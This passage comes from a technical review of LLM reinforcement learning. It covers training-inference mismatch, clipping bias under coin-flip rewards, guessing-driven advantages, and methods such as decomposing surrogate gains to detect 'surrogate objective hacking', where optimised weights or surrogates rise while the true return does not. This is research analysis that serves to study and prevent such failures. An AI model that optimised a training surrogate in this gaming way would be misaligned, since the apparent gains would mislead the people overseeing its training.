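The comparison of clipping ranges is harder to interpret. Although the researchers set the range themselves, raising its upper edge both changes which tokens lose their gradient and lets the policy move further on the tokens that keep it. Switching to GSPO changes the ratio, the range and the clipped fraction at once. In both cases, the evidence linking token-level weights to growing discrepancy is close to correlational.

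Even the results with injected weights don't establish why the discrepancy grows. Weights of 0 and 2 on unlikely tokens both made it grow, although at any given policy they produce exactly opposite spurious terms, because w − 1 is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. If the growth came from following the spurious term in a particular direction, reversing the term should have slowed it, at least at first.

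Update size doesn't explain both results either. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability. Unlikely tokens therefore dominate an update, and tripling their weight resembles raising the learning rate. A weight of 0 removes those large gradients, so it should have had the opposite effect. Perhaps the two programs agree best near the original model and any steady departure makes them agree less, or perhaps the two weights cause the damage in different ways. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

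The random weights are also a weaker control than they look, because they add little noise. Independent weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 raise a token's mean squared gradient by only 4%, and a batch averages over a very large number of tokens. The test shows that a little extra noise is harmless, but larger amounts might not be.

### Does a growing spurious term show that training pursues it?

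Dong and colleagues tracked the spurious term using the sum of A·(w − 1) over all tokens in a step. This sum grew during training in the run with δ = 2. They found no comparable growth in the plain GSPO run when they computed the sum with the weights that run would have had. They present this as direct numerical evidence of hacking.

With δ = 2, the sum is the total advantage of all unlikely tokens, so it also grows when unlikely tokens become more common. If a correct response with A = +1 contains 12 of them and a wrong response with A = −1 contains 10, the sum is 2. If entropy rises and both counts triple, the sum becomes 6, although unlikely tokens are no more strongly linked to success than before. Entropy did rise sharply in the runs with injected weights. The sum also lacks the division by length in GSPO's objective, so longer responses would inflate it as well. An average per unlikely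 token would have been more informative.

The spurious term can also grow without training optimizing for it. The weights depend on stored probabilities, so the gradient does not account for how the current update will change later weights or widen the discrepancy. Training can still move steadily in a biased direction, as in the rare-token example. Showing that it does would require comparing the actual updates with the gradient of the spurious term, and Dong and colleagues do not report that comparison.

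The measure of discrepancy has a similar weakness. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact identity for a token's ratio:

p/q − 1 = (1 − p)·(exp(d) − 1)

Here d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. With d = 0.1, the ratio p/q is about 1.001 for a token with p = 0.99 and about 1.1 for a token with p = 0.05. In their measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of d hardly varied with the token's probability. The standard deviation of p/q will therefore rise as a policy becomes less certain, even if the two programs are no further apart in log-odds.

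This effect probably contributed to the growth in the discrepancy in the runs with injected weights, where entropy surged. But it can't explain all of the growth, because in those same runs the discrepancy rose noticeably while entropy still looked normal. In the runs with token-level clipping, entropy fell, which on its own should have reduced the discrepancy.

Dong and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain why collapse is so hard to reverse. The generator samples the tokens, so a token to which it assigns too high a probability is more likely to enter the batch. The average of p/q among unlikely tokens was therefore below 1, and it kept falling during training. A larger discrepancy distorts the weights more, and they argue that the distorted weights then enlarge the discrepancy. Their results with injected weights support this last step, but the loop as a whole is an interpretation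 of curves that rise together. They acknowledge that the choice of model, data, software or hardware may produce other kinds of instability.

### Numerical precision

A simpler explanation is rounding error. Most training runs use BF16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits. FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but it has 11 significant binary digits and covers a smaller range. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16 virtually eliminates the discrepancy between training and inference and makes training more stable. It concludes that precision is the fundamental problem.

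Dong and colleagues found traces of rounding. Late in training, the generator's probabilities clustered at particular values, and a simulation of a softmax in BF16 reproduced the clusters. In the simulation, rounding gave the ratio of the two probabilities a standard deviation of 0.0048, about a third of the discrepancy that the 30-billion-parameter model started with. Rounding can cause the initial discrepancy, but it does not by itself explain why the discrepancy grows while the number format stays the same, or why changing the weights speeds up the growth.

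Researchers also disagree about whether higher precision is enough to prevent collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that FP16 failed to prevent it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model, and its validation accuracy collapsed at around step 300, as the discrepancy rose sharply. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the discrepancy. They suspect that noisy gradients move the model into regions where small numerical differences have large effects.

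Like Dong and colleagues' explanation, this one treats the growth as a product of training. The two differ on whether noise or bias is responsible, and a lower learning rate reduces the effect of either. Zhang and colleagues' index of discrepancy adds up differences over a whole response, so longer responses can raise it too. In their runs, the average response tripled in length at around step 100. Only token-level TIS prevented collapse among the importance-sampling corrections they tried, which agrees with the benefit of TIS in the larger model.

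### Expert routing

Routing is another possible explanation, at least for mixture-of-experts models. A router makes a discrete choice, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts in the two programs, which changes the input to every later layer. Yu and colleagues found that the programs' logits differed by small, bounded amounts in a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were equally small but a few were very large, and these became more common as the two programs used different experts in more layers. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also concludes that inconsistent routing amplifies the discrepancy.

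This would explain why the discrepancy grew so much faster in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in the dense 7B model, and Dong and colleagues suggest the same cause. Routing and biased weights are compatible explanations, because biased weights could shift the model modestly and routing could amplify that shift into a large discrepancy.

One remedy, routing replay, records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use them too. *Relax* (2026) tested it on the same model and data set that Dong and colleagues used. Replay cut the discrepancy in log-probabilities by about 38%, but the reward curves were the same with and without it. So a moderate reduction in the discrepancy need not change the return, though runs that stop before instability sets in can't show whether replay would have prevented a collapse. *PR2* (2026) notes, however, that recorded routes become outdated as the router changes,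 so the trainer computes the gradient for experts the current model would not select.

### Stale samples

Samples can also come from outdated parameters, especially in asynchronous systems, where the generator keeps sampling while the trainer updates the parameters. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates this problem from the software mismatch by computing a third probability, using the trainer's software with the generator's parameters. In the paper's runs, the gap caused by software stayed roughly constant, while the gap caused by outdated parameters grew because each biased update enlarged the next gap.

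The constant gap seems to contradict the results of Dong and colleagues, whose measure excludes staleness by comparing both programs at the same parameters. Both results can be right if the software gap grows mainly in mixture-of-experts models or late in training. Li and colleagues trained small dense models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, for only 40 steps, and Dong and colleagues' dense model changed by just 2% over a longer run.

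Li and colleagues also trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles while the generator used a low-precision format. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy, while PPO reached 26.2% with clipping and 0% without it. Removing the clip can therefore be far worse than keeping it and accepting its bias. These runs compare clipping with no clipping in a small dense model, so they don't refute the finding that a narrower clipping range speeds up the discrepancy.

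### Tests by other groups

The strongest independent test removes the discrepancy altogether. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generator that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM on Qwen3-30B-A3B and DAPO-Math-17k. With vLLM, performance began to fall after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward reached 0.534.

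These runs used REINFORCE, which makes a single update per batch and has no clip, so the discrepancy can destabilise this model even without clipping. This supports Dong and colleagues' claim that the discrepancy acts as an unintended weight, but does not test their claim that clipping adds to it.

The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, with GRPO and ordinary clipping. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93, and two more seeds gave broadly the same result. With vLLM and old probabilities recomputed by the trainer, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. Clipping was active in both cases, so clipping alone doesn't cause collapse in a dense model. Combining TIS with rejecting responses whose total discrepancy was too large gave results close to VeXact's.

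The researchers also describe something close to surrogate hacking. They hypothesise that the optimiser exploits numerical quirks of the trainer, producing improvements that disappear once the generator runs the new parameters. In the first ten steps of one run with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. The zero is surprising because Yang and colleagues found that slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 moved in the right direction in an ordinary GRPO update. They attribute this to interference from other tokens, which exact arithmetic would not remove. The hypothesis may still be correct, but this measurement needs repeating.

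Marek and Ryabinin narrow down which part of the discrepancy's spurious term causes harm. The gradient of that term consists of the drift plus a change in how advantages and gradients covary under q instead of p. Their method, score centering, subtracts only the drift. At each position, it averages ∇log p under the generator's probabilities and subtracts the result from the sampled token's gradient. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with a heavily quantized generator, which stores its numbers at very low precision, score centering outperformed TIS and the other corrections tested. Removing the drift was therefore enough for stable training in this setting. They cite Dong and colleagues as reaching the same diagnosis of bias and feedback.

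The danger was limited in Li and colleagues' experiments with mild quantization, where the uncorrected policy gradient trained stably for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions. When the generator was out of date instead of quantized, their 0.6-billion-parameter model ended at 12.2% accuracy with score centering alone, compared with 32.0% when they combined it with importance sampling.

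A brief literature search found no independent replication of the injected-weight experiments, and the closest related result seems to conflict with them. Yang and colleagues multiply each token's advantage by α·p + (1 − α), which gives unlikely tokens less weight. With α = 0.3, a token with p = 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.72 and a near-certain token gets almost 1. This is a lasting, probability-linked bias of the kind Dong and colleagues warn against, yet it improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on logic puzzles by 35.9% relative to GRPO. The 80/20 rule favours uncertain tokens instead, and it also beat GRPO on logic puzzles in Le and colleagues' tests.

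Those gains came from dense models, in which Dong and colleagues saw very little growth in the discrepancy. A biased weight may well help a dense model learn faster but destabilise a mixture-of-experts model over a long run. VeXact would keep the discrepancy at zero, so repeating the injected-weight runs with it would show whether the weights also lower accuracy directly.

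## Does clipping teach the policy something the reward does not?

When a reward carries information, it is hard to separate its effect on the policy from that of the update rule, including clipping, which amounts to weighting samples by 0 or 1. If a coin flip replaces the reward, every policy has the same expected return of 0.5, so any steady change in behaviour must come from the optimiser.

### Training on coin flips

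Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that its developers had specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt, ε = 0.2 and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. After 300 steps its accuracy had risen by these amounts:

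| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points, although at 0.001 only about one prompt in a batch of 64 had any rewarded response. With a probability of 0, all the advantages were zero, so the model did not change.

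Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though nothing ran the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28% or 35% (the paper gives both figures). Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Without this training, making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so writing code more often probably explains much of the gain. One OLMo model also wrote code in 98% of its answers but was less accurate when it did.

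### Runs without clipping

Each batch of responses supplied eight successive updates, so the probability ratios could move away from 1 and clipping could take effect. Shao and colleagues removed clipping by switching it off in the loss, by using the whole batch for each update, or by shrinking the batch to the size of one update. The last two methods keep every ratio at 1, so clipping has no effect.

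Training with clipping on random rewards improved accuracy consistently across random seeds, while training without clipping produced no meaningful improvement on average. The average probability of the model's tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of clipping, because the runs with altered batch sizes made an eighth as many updates and might have stayed flat for that reason alone. Switching clipping off in the loss keeps the number of updates the same, but the results of those runs varied greatly between seeds, and some reached high accuracy. In these experiments, clipping evidently made the gain more reliable but was not necessary for it.

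### Why random advantages might not cancel

Random advantages average to zero and don't depend on the response. Shao and colleagues' runs used each response in only one update, so the advantages in an update were also independent of the policy's current parameters. Without clipping, the average of r·A and its gradient are therefore both zero.

With clipping, random advantages no longer cancel outside the band from 1−ε to 1+ε, because only the samples that pull the ratio back towards 1 keep their gradient. Shao and colleagues derive the resulting average gradient. It is also the gradient of a simple penalty, which makes the effect easier to see:

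average surrogate = −μ · average of [ max(0, r − 1 − ε) + max(0, 1 − ε − r) ]

Here μ is half the average size of the advantages. With random rewards, the clipped objective therefore amounts to a penalty for leaving the band.

Such a penalty pulls the policy back towards the old one, which doesn't obviously favour likely tokens. The asymmetry arises because the band's width is proportional to a token's old probability. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.02. The table shows the band for old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 at ε = 0.2, and the change in the token's logit that would move its probability to each edge, with the other logits fixed.

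| Old probability | Clipping range | Logit change to lower edge | Logit change to upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1.08 | −1.25 | none reaches it |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | −0.23 | +0.18 |

Suppose that noise from earlier updates has moved each logit by 0.2, up or down with equal chance. The likely token's probability is now 0.917 or 0.880, both well inside its clipping range. The unlikely token's probability is about 0.0122, which is above its range, or 0.0082, which is still inside it. The next update pushes the unlikely token down on average if it rose, while the pushes cancel if it fell. Equal random movements therefore produce a net push against the unlikely token, and the probability it loses goes mostly to likelier ones. With larger movements, both edges of the range take effect, but the downward push is still stronger because the gradient of r is proportional to r.

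Before the random-reward experiments, DAPO's developers had noticed, with correct rewards, that the upper clipping limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and they raised it for that reason. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes the passage where they explain this. Shao and colleagues at first offered the clipping bias as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work, but their revised abstract of February 2026 presents it as the explanation for the random-reward results.

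### Leaked problems and a weak starting score

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had already seen benchmark problems such as those in MATH-500 during its original training, so random rewards may only have helped it recall them. On newly generated calculation problems, which could not have leaked, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME are consistent with this explanation. The gains from faulty rewards were around 10 points on the 2024 problems but largely vanished on the 2025 problems, which were published after the models were released.

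*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers of the network in which training activates memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That could include questions the model learned to solve without recalling a memorised answer, so the evidence partly assumes its conclusion.

Leakage can explain why amplifying likely outputs improves scores on these tests. It doesn't explain why an update that carries no information would amplify them, so the leakage explanation is compatible with the clipping account.

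The starting score is another weakness. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind understate how well the untrained models perform. In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, putting a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did. Because the model's accuracy changes so easily, it is a poor measure of what an optimiser has taught the model.

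### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training data, group size and clipping range, but different training software. Their results contradict those of Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

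They support this by splitting the surrogate into the unclipped sum of r·A over a response and the correction from clipping at the upper edge, then bounding their relative size. With their training settings, the unclipped sum is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound's factor of 17 can't rule out the clipping bias, because the bound compares average sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped part has random signs, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The clipping bias does not have random signs, and a correction a seventeenth of the size that always pointed the same way would catch up after about 17², or roughly 290, updates. Shao and colleagues' runs made about 2,400, at eight updates per step. The real correction is surely less consistent in direction, and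 the bound concerns the surrogate's value while the dispute is about its gradient, so this calculation doesn't estimate the bias.

The training runs are better evidence than the bound. Chen and colleagues also used random rewards without clipping to train a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. With clipping, it improved without that collapse. So clipping isn't necessary for a gain, and the gain isn't confined to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take the Llama result as evidence against the leakage account, but it is weak evidence because they report that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

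The two groups agree that clipping makes the policy more certain. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which fits the rise in token probabilities that Shao and colleagues saw only with clipping. Entropy rose without clipping because it is a curved function of the probabilities, so random updates that cancel on average can still change it. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that small random updates lower entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and raise it when the probability is higher.

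Whether greater certainty improves accuracy is disputed. On harder problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated under random rewards without improving much. Concentrating on its most likely answers helps a policy only if those answers tend to be right.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of the G responses to a prompt are correct, correct rewards would give those n responses a total centred reward of n(G − n)/G. The expected loss from using random rewards instead is the same amount, so it shrinks as n rises from G/2 towards G but always equals the whole original signal. With 12 correct answers out of 16, for example, the signal and the expected loss are both 3, which leaves no signal on average. The calculation can explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they improve.

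A simpler possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts from an unusually bad point. If placeholder text can add 19 points, many small changes to the parameters might do so too. Clipping would then make the improvement steadier but would not be its only source. No one has tested this directly, but other results fit it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO could move a model's reasoning scores considerably in either direction under random rewards, while two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left the scores roughly unchanged. In a simple choice problem without a language model, they also found that GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while the plain policy gradient did not. This supports the idea that the optimiser is biased, but the bias may not come from clipping, because GRPO also differs from the plain policy gradient in other ways.

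The training prompts matter as well, because an optimiser that amplifies likely outputs can only amplify those that the prompts elicit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematics problems. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC.

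### Correct answers reached by guessing

In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (September 2026), Wang, Basu and colleagues use similar words for a different problem. They study training with correct rewards, where a response may reach the right answer by luck. Their argument doesn't depend on clipping and applies in full when every ratio is 1.

In a group with n₊ correct and n₋ wrong responses, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of √(n₋/n₊). A single correct answer among 16 gets √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing alone yields four correct answers out of 16 on average. A single correct answer may well be a guess, yet it gets the largest advantage a correct response can get. Wang, Basu and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the advantage that comes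 from guessing.

They argue that the problem extends to ordinary mathematics data, since about 56% of the 7,399 training problems they classified have short answers from a limited set. But most of these answers are hard to guess, and by their own categories a random guess would be right on only about 1.5% of the whole set. They also report that choosing uniformly among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but that must be the ten answers' combined share. Always giving the most common answer scores only 2.69%, and a uniform choice among the ten can't score higher than that.

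The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage c and every wrong one −c·n₊/n₋. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 34.24 with GRPO to 36.61 with SignBalance on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 42.80 to 43.78 on a 3-billion-parameter model. The gains were largest on some multiple-choice tests, as the theory predicts, but the smaller model's score on MATH-500 fell from 56.6 to 53.6. One of the larger gains, 6.26 points on SAT questions, probably represents only four more correct answers, since all scores on that test are multiples of 1/64.

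SignBalance doesn't distinguish a guess from a reasoned answer either, because both still receive c. It does change how much each prompt counts. For a prompt with success rate p, the expected gradient is ∇p divided by √(p(1−p)) under GRPO and ∇p divided by 1−p under SignBalance with c = 1. At a success rate of 1/16, the multipliers on ∇p are about 4.1 for GRPO and 1.1 for SignBalance. At 15/16, they are about 4.1 and 16. SignBalance therefore shifts weight from prompts the model rarely gets right to those it usually gets right. That may be why it helps on tests with few possible answers, but the shift would be the same on prompts where the answer can't be guessed.

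The verifier rewards lucky guesses, so a policy that guesses better gets a higher return. Learning from these guesses is therefore not surrogate objective hacking. If the designer wanted the policy to reason, the problem is that the reward doesn't require it.

### From an uninformative update to a hacked surrogate

The random-reward runs don't show surrogate objective hacking either. Every policy has an expected return of 0.5 on a coin-flip reward, so the return can't fall as the surrogate rises. Accuracy, which the designers of such models care about, went up. Neither Shao's group nor Chen's reports how the surrogate changed. The penalty formula implies that the average surrogate on fresh responses can't exceed zero, so the clipping bias has little room to raise it.

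With several passes over one batch, the policy could instead fit the chance advantages in that batch and raise its surrogate from zero to as much as 0.19 (ε times the average size of the advantages, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.967), while the return stayed at 0.5. But this gain would come from fitting noise, and an unclipped objective would allow it too.

To test whether clipping lowers the return, an experiment needs a correct reward, so that the return can fall. Researchers could run two updates from the same checkpoint on the same responses, one with clipping and one without. They would score both policies with the same clipped surrogate, on the training responses and on unused responses from the old policy, and measure each policy's accuracy on fresh runs. If the clipped update repeatedly gave a higher surrogate and lower accuracy across many checkpoints and seeds, clipping would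 have raised the surrogate while lowering the return. Recording entropy and the probabilities of the clipped tokens would show whether the push against unlikely tokens was responsible.

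## Detecting the problem and preventing it

A developer cannot tell from a rise in the weighted surrogate alone whether the policy or the weights caused it. They can separate the two effects with simple algebra if both measurements use the same batch of samples.

### Splitting a rise in the surrogate

Let θ₀ and w₀ be the policy's parameters and the weights before an update, and θ₁ and w₁ the same quantities afterwards. Then

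J(θ₁, w₁) − J(θ₀, w₀) = [J(θ₁, w₀) − J(θ₀, w₀)] + [J(θ₁, w₁) − J(θ₁, w₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from changing the policy while keeping the old weights. The second is the change due to the weights, and because it compares two values for the same policy, none of it can be an improvement in return.

Suppose a batch holds four responses, every weight starts at 1, and one round of training changes both the policy and the weights:

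| Advantage | New ratio | New clipped term | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |

The surrogate starts at 0. It rises to (1.2 + 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.9)/4 = 0.10 with the new policy and the old weights, and to 0.625 with the new policy and the new weights. The training log therefore shows a gain of 0.625, of which 0.10 comes from the policy and 0.525 from the weights.

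The order of the two steps matters slightly. Changing the weights first would attribute 0.50 to them and 0.125 to the policy, because the policy's progress on the successes counts for more once successes have more weight. The formula's order is more conservative, since it attributes to the policy only its gain under the old weights.

The same split works for weights that a trainer computes from the policy's output. Here w₀ is the set of weights computed from the old policy, and the second bracket shows any rise in a confidence weight, even if that weight has a stop-gradient. The split requires one extra pass of the new policy over the old batch, but a trainer that makes several updates per batch already does most of that computation.

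### Checking the policy's part against the return

The first bracket can rise without the policy getting better. In the door game, where the weights had no effect, the unclipped surrogate rose by 0.34 while the return fell by 0.14. The policy may also have fitted chance errors in the advantages of one batch. If earlier updates have already distorted the weights, the first bracket is distorted too. With old weights of 2, 2, 0 and 0, for example, the policy could make both failed responses more likely without changing the bracket. Computing the policy's part again with every weight set to 1 reveals this distortion.

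Only fresh runs of the new policy measure its return, and they take a lot of compute. At a success rate near 50%, each policy must give about 20,000 answers before a one-percentage-point difference between them equals two standard errors. Testing both policies on the same problems reduces the number of answers needed, but few developers would have the compute to run the test after every update. It is more realistic to compare checkpoints several updates apart and use the split for the updates in between.

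Several easily computed quantities help explain a gap between surrogate and return. One is the average weight, logged separately for samples with positive and negative advantages (1.5 and 0.5 in the example). Another is the covariance of the weights with the clipped terms, which is 0.525 in the example. It equals the weights' part there because it started at zero and the mean weight stayed at 1. Steady growth in the covariance while the return stays flat is better evidence of hacking than a positive covariance alone, which DAPO's fixed averaging produces even without hacking whenever correct answers are longer than wrong ones.

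The probability ratios also need to be recorded separately for positive and negative advantages. If ratios on failed responses climb above 1+ε while the weights on those responses fall, training is shrinking the corrective gradient instead of correcting the policy. A batch-wide average would hide this because successes and failures move in opposite directions.

### Dividing by the total weight

The simplest safeguard divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights:

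J_norm = Σ w_i·m_i / Σ w_i

Doubling every weight now changes nothing, so an optimiser can't raise the surrogate by inflating all the weights together. But the derivative with respect to one weight is

∂J_norm/∂w_i = (m_i − J_norm) / Σ w_i

so a trainable weight still rises whenever its term is above the weighted average. Weights of 2, 2, 0 and 0 lift the surrogate from 0 to 1 in the example before the policy has moved at all. Normalisation stops inflation and leaves reallocation open, as λ-GRPO's softmax does.

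*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of normalisation in ActFocus, a method for training language models as agents. An agent writes out its reasoning and then issues a short command, such as a move in a puzzle. In one set-up with Sokoban, a box-pushing game, about 4% of the generated tokens belonged to commands. ActFocus gives reasoning tokens a weight α below 1 and command tokens a weight of at least 1, with higher weights where a frozen reference model is less certain.

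He et al. divide the loss by the total weight so that α and their other setting control only how the gradient is distributed across tokens. Without this division, lowering α would mostly shrink the loss. If 4% of tokens are commands with weight 1 and the rest have a hypothetical α of 0.1, the average weight per token is 0.136. Commands then carry 29% of the total weight instead of 4%, so each command token counts about seven times as much as it would under uniform weights.

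No optimiser trains these weights, and the score of certainty comes from a frozen model, so the policy can't raise them through a gradient. Training α on the surrogate would be a different matter. Suppose GRPO gives a successful run an advantage of +1 and a failed run −1, both runs contain 10 command tokens, and the successful one has 100 reasoning tokens while the failed one has 200. At the start of an update

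J_norm = −100α / (300α + 20)

This value rises from −0.31 at α = 1 to 0 at α = 0. An optimiser would discard the reasoning tokens because failed runs had more of them, whether or not those tokens were useful for training.

ActFocus with hand-set weights did better than uniform weights in all the PPO comparisons that He and colleagues report. The final success rate rose from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 16.2% to 81.4% on Sudoku with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. These gains support the choice of weights but provide little evidence about normalisation, because the uniform baseline also divides by its total weight.

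### Charging for the weight

A penalty can limit how far training moves a weight. The quadratic penalty in the earlier two-sample example halved the spurious gain, and DARO uses a logarithmic one. Zhou and colleagues group prompts by pass rate, the share p of sampled responses that are correct, and train one weight per group. *A Summary and Showcase of My First Research Project*, an undated blog post by a DARO co-author, explains that a separate weight for each problem would have been hopeless because a typical run shows the model each problem only once or twice. The co-author also feared that training would lower the loss by driving the weights to extreme values, and calls this "weight hacking". That informal term fits trained weights more closely than "objective-level hacking" does.

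DARO minimises a loss, so the signs are the reverse of those for a surrogate. Write L for a group's loss, which is minus its average clipped term, and w for its weight. Zhou and colleagues wanted every group to contribute equally, which means w·L = C for some constant C. They therefore looked for a penalty N(w) that makes this the optimum. Setting the derivative of w·L + N(w) to zero gives

L + N′(w) = 0

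Substituting L = C/w gives N′(w) = −C/w, and integrating gives N(w) = −C·ln w. With C = 1, each group's loss becomes

w·L − ln w

and its minimum is at w = 1/L. The derivation assumes that L is positive. The table shows what happens otherwise:

| Weight w | w·L − ln w when L = 0.2 | w·L − ln w when L = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −0.61 | −2.61 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −7.00 |
| 100 | 15.39 | −24.61 |

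For L = 0.2, the loss is lowest at w = 5. For L = −0.2, both terms fall as w grows, so there is no minimum and the weight can grow without limit. There is also no minimum at L = 0. The logarithm stops a weight from shrinking to zero, which is the danger when every loss is positive, but it encourages growth. A negative L means that the group's surrogate is positive, so the penalty fails in the groups where raising the weight already lowers the weighted loss.

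Adding one more term would fix this. With a penalty of c·(w − 1 − ln w), the best weight is c/(c + L), which exists whenever L is greater than −c. For c = 1, it is 0.83 at L = 0.2 and 1.25 at L = −0.2. The weight still moves in the direction that improves the surrogate, because the penalty limits only how far it moves.

### What DARO's loss measures before the policy moves

Whether L is positive has surprisingly little to do with learning. When every ratio is 1, each clipped term equals its advantage, which is √((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. DARO averages over tokens, so each response counts in proportion to its length. For a group of prompts with pass rate p, adding up the terms and dividing by the group's tokens gives

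L = √(p(1−p)) · (mean length of wrong answers − mean length of correct answers) / (mean length of all answers)

DARO divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which changes the size of L but not its sign. For a given pass rate, the loss therefore depends only on the difference in average length between wrong and correct answers. If half the answers are correct, and the wrong ones average 600 tokens and the correct ones 400, L is 0.2 and the best weight is 5. If the two lengths are swapped, L is −0.2 and no best weight exists. If the lengths are equal, L is zero.

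Training moves the policy only slightly away from this starting point. Zhou and colleagues trained on 128 prompts per step and made two updates, each on half of the prompts, so the policy had been updated at most once since it generated the responses. The loss that sets the weights therefore stayed close to a measure of length. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers were systematically longer in their runs, and if that pattern held for DARO, most of its losses would be positive. But pass rates from 1/8 to 7/8 make seven groups, so an update on 64 prompts has only about nine prompts per group, and chance could reverse the sign of a group's loss.

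The paper's formula for L differs from this one because of two mistakes. The third equation correctly defines the loss with a minus sign in front of the clipped terms, so that minimizing it rewards correct answers. That sign disappears in the appendix, in the step that simplifies the approximation, and is missing from the fourth equation. An earlier step in the appendix multiplies the sum of the lengths by the sum of the advantages, instead of multiplying each length by its own response's advantage. As a result, the formula contains the total lengths of correct and wrong answers instead of the mean lengths.

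These errors change the conclusions. With answers of equal length and a pass rate of 1/8, the true starting loss is zero, but the printed formula gives about −0.25 because there are seven times as many wrong answers as right ones. Restoring the minus sign changes this to +0.25 but gives −0.25 for a group with a pass rate of 7/8. Either way, the approximation predicts negative losses for some groups, and the penalty has no minimum for them. Zhou and colleagues report that their approximation matches the losses they measured. That would be surprising for the printed formula, so they may have plotted a different version.

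The code would settle the question, but two searches found no public repository. The preprint listing for Zhou and colleagues has no link to code, and according to the blog post, it will be released after the submission process. The loss in the code must have the correct sign for the policy, since otherwise training would have made correct answers less likely, but how it handles a negative group loss is unknown.

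### DARO's results

The fair comparison is with DAPO, which in these experiments used the same clipping, averaging and filtering of prompts as DARO, but no trained weights. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | DAPO, main result | DARO, main result | DAPO, step 300 | DARO, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
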